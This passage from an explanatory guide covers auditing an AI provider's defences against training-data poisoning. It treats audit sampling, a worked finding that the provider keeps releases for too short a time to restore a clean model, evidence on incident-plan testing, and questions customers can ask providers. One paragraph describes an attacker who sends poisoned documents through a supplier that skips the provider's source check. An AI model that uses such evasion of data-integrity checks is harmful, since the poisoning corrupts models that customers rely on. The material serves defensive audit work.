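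| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one record fails, the auditor needs a sample of 93 with no other failure to support the 5% limit.

Auditors often use smaller samples. For manual controls that staff use as needed, Wolf & Company's *Successful Sampling for HITRUST Certification* gives a minimum of 25 items from a population of 250 or more, and 10% of a population between 50 and 249. For the invented provider's 80 incident records, the minimum is 8. But if all 8 are clean, staff could still have mishandled as many as 23 of the 80, at the same confidence level.

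The arithmetic also requires random selection. *Sampling Methodologies*, a handbook for examiners at the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bank regulator, states that examiners can't draw conclusions about a whole population from items they chose by judgement. HITRUST accepts "haphazard" selection, in which the assessor picks items without a system. An auditor who selects items this way shouldn't quote the percentages in the table.

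Even a large random sample doesn't show how a control would perform against an attack designed to avoid it. Suppose the provider checks the source of incoming documents, and the check worked for all 59 records in a random sample. If documents from one small supplier skip the check, an attacker who learns this can send all 250 poisoned documents through that supplier. The check would then miss every poisoned document, even though it may fail for only one ordinary document in a thousand.

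*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* raises a similar objection to a study of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic security measures. Of the 200 software vulnerabilities the study drew at random, 137 could have affected its four hypothetical firms, and the scheme at least partly dealt with 98.5% of those. Real attackers choose which vulnerabilities to use and exploit only about 5% of them, so the scheme's real success rate is probably well below 98.5%. An auditor of an AI provider should therefore also let a red team look for the weakest point in the provider's defences.

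### A provider with complete documents and no clean copy

Suppose an auditor visits the invented provider on day 147. The provider has every document on the list drawn from the standards, including a poisoning playbook and a backup plan. But it deletes releases after 30 days. It still had the day-0 release during the earlier incident only because an engineer had saved a copy for another project, and nobody has changed the deletion rule since.

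An audit of the documents would find little wrong, because the backup plan sets a retention period, the hashes match, and staff restored the previous week's release in a test last spring. A sample of backup records would also show no problems, because the software saved and deleted every release on schedule.

For the restore test, the auditor asks staff to assume that false documents arrived on day 98, just after that day's release. That is 49 days before the test, the same delay as in the real incident. Staff identify the day-98 release as the right copy within minutes, but then find that the software deleted it 19 days ago. The oldest release they have is from day 119.

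The auditor's finding might read:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The provider's plan promises to restore a clean service after any integrity incident. |
| What we found | The provider keeps releases for 30 days. Its last poisoning incident took 49 days to discover. In our test, staff had no release that predated the corruption. |
| Cause | The storage team set the limit to control costs. Nobody compared it with detection delays, and the review of the last incident did not change it. |
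| Consequence | The provider would have to train a new model from scratch, at a cost of about $2.88 million over 60 days. With a clean release, it could retrain in 14 days for $672,000. |
| Grade | High |
| Action | Stop automatic deletion today. Keep every release for at least 56 days and every fourth one for a year, with the matching datasets. |
| Owner and dates | Head of operations. New rule in force by day 154; first retest on day 175. |

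The requirement is the hardest part to write because the published rules let the provider set the retention period. The auditor therefore relies on the provider's own promise. If the provider has made no promise, managers could reply that they broke no rule, and the auditor might have to present the point as advice.

A simple grading scale is enough. A finding is high if staff could not complete a stage of the response, medium if they completed it late or only by departing from the plan, and low if a record was wrong but the response would have worked. The auditor should not lower a high grade to medium, even if managers argue that the provider recovered last time, because that recovery depended on a copy that the plan didn't require anyone to keep.

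The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for application providers are a good model for follow-up. Under them, auditors confirm that each finding has a remediation plan with an owner, dates, a status and evidence of completion, and that someone has verified the fix in use. A signed retention rule wouldn't be enough here, because the retained copies need time to age. If deletion stops on day 147, the oldest release is still the one from day 119, which won't be 56 days old until day 175. An auditor who retested on day 161 would find the right rule but no usable copy. At the retest, the auditor should choose a new date of corruption so that staff can't prepare a single copy in advance.

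The auditor should tell managers about the failure on the same day instead of waiting for the final report, because the provider loses another old release each week that the 30-day rule continues.

Deadlines need enforcement too. The ECB has since reported that banks have long-standing deficiencies in how they handle risk data and have been slow to fix them, partly because the repairs are costly and risky. The invented provider doesn't have that excuse, because old releases are cheap to store. If it misses the deadline, the auditor should report the delay to the board.

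### Do audited plans work better in real incidents?

No published study appears to compare audited incident plans with unaudited ones in real incidents, whether poisoning or ordinary attacks. The closest evidence is about whether organisations test their plans.

Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organisations that regularly hold tabletop exercises and breach drills are 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. The insurance broker compared organisations' own descriptions of their security with their insurance claims. As with HITRUST's figures on certified organisations, those that run exercises may also take more security precautions in general, which could explain the difference. The figure also measures how often breaches happen, so it is weak evidence of how well organisations handle them.

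Two other results have similar weaknesses. In an IBM study covered by *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, having and testing an incident plan had the third-strongest association with lower breach costs among 26 factors. Cisco's *Continuity and recovery on the path towards resiliency* reports that organisations that regularly did five kinds of recovery test were almost 2.5 times as likely to keep their business running as those that did none. Cisco sells security products, and organisations that can afford five kinds of test probably have other advantages.

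None of the 18 studies in the review was a randomised trial. Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* says more broadly that nobody measures how well cybersecurity policies work, so policymakers can't compare them. The review's main conclusion is that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. This still supports testing, because an auditor who reads only documents learns mostly whether the control exists.

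### What a customer without audit rights can ask

The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix requires service agreements to include a right to audit, but a small customer may not have the bargaining power to get one. It can still ask questions that a provider would find hard to answer well if it hadn't prepared for an incident.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
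| How old is the oldest release you could restore, and how long did your slowest discovery of a data problem take? | Two figures, with the first comfortably larger | "We back up every day." |
| Which release and datasets is our model built on? | A specific list within a day or two | "We would need to look into that," followed by weeks of silence |
| Who can withdraw a release at 3 a.m. on a Sunday? | A role, a deputy and the date of the last test | "Our security team works around the clock." |
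| What went wrong in your last poisoning exercise? | A fault, and the date someone fixed it | "Everything went to plan." |
| After you delete bad data, when do you consider the incident over? | After repairing and testing every affected model | "Once we have removed the data." |
| How can we check that our model file has not changed? | A hash or signature that the customer can verify | A copy of a certificate |

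The second question is a small trace test, which the provider can answer without revealing anything about other customers. The last question follows the Cloud Security Alliance's advice that customers demand verifiable evidence of model integrity controls before they buy.

A provider may reasonably refuse to disclose detection thresholds or known triggers, because those details could help an attacker. Dates, response times and retention periods are much less sensitive, and a provider that won't share them even under a confidentiality agreement may not know them.

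Customers can ask for more when a contract comes up for renewal. The alliance advises them to require regular assurance reports from the companies whose AI applications they use, with a right to audit the evidence behind those reports. It suggests spot checks on the most important suppliers, since a customer can't assess every company in the chain. It also recommends joint incident exercises with providers. If a provider won't take part, the customer can run its own exercise, starting with a mock warning that its model may be poisoned. It can then time how long its staff take to find everyone who relied on the model's answers.

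A customer can run a basic escalation test by phoning the provider's emergency number at night, saying that the call is a test, and asking who could withdraw a model release.
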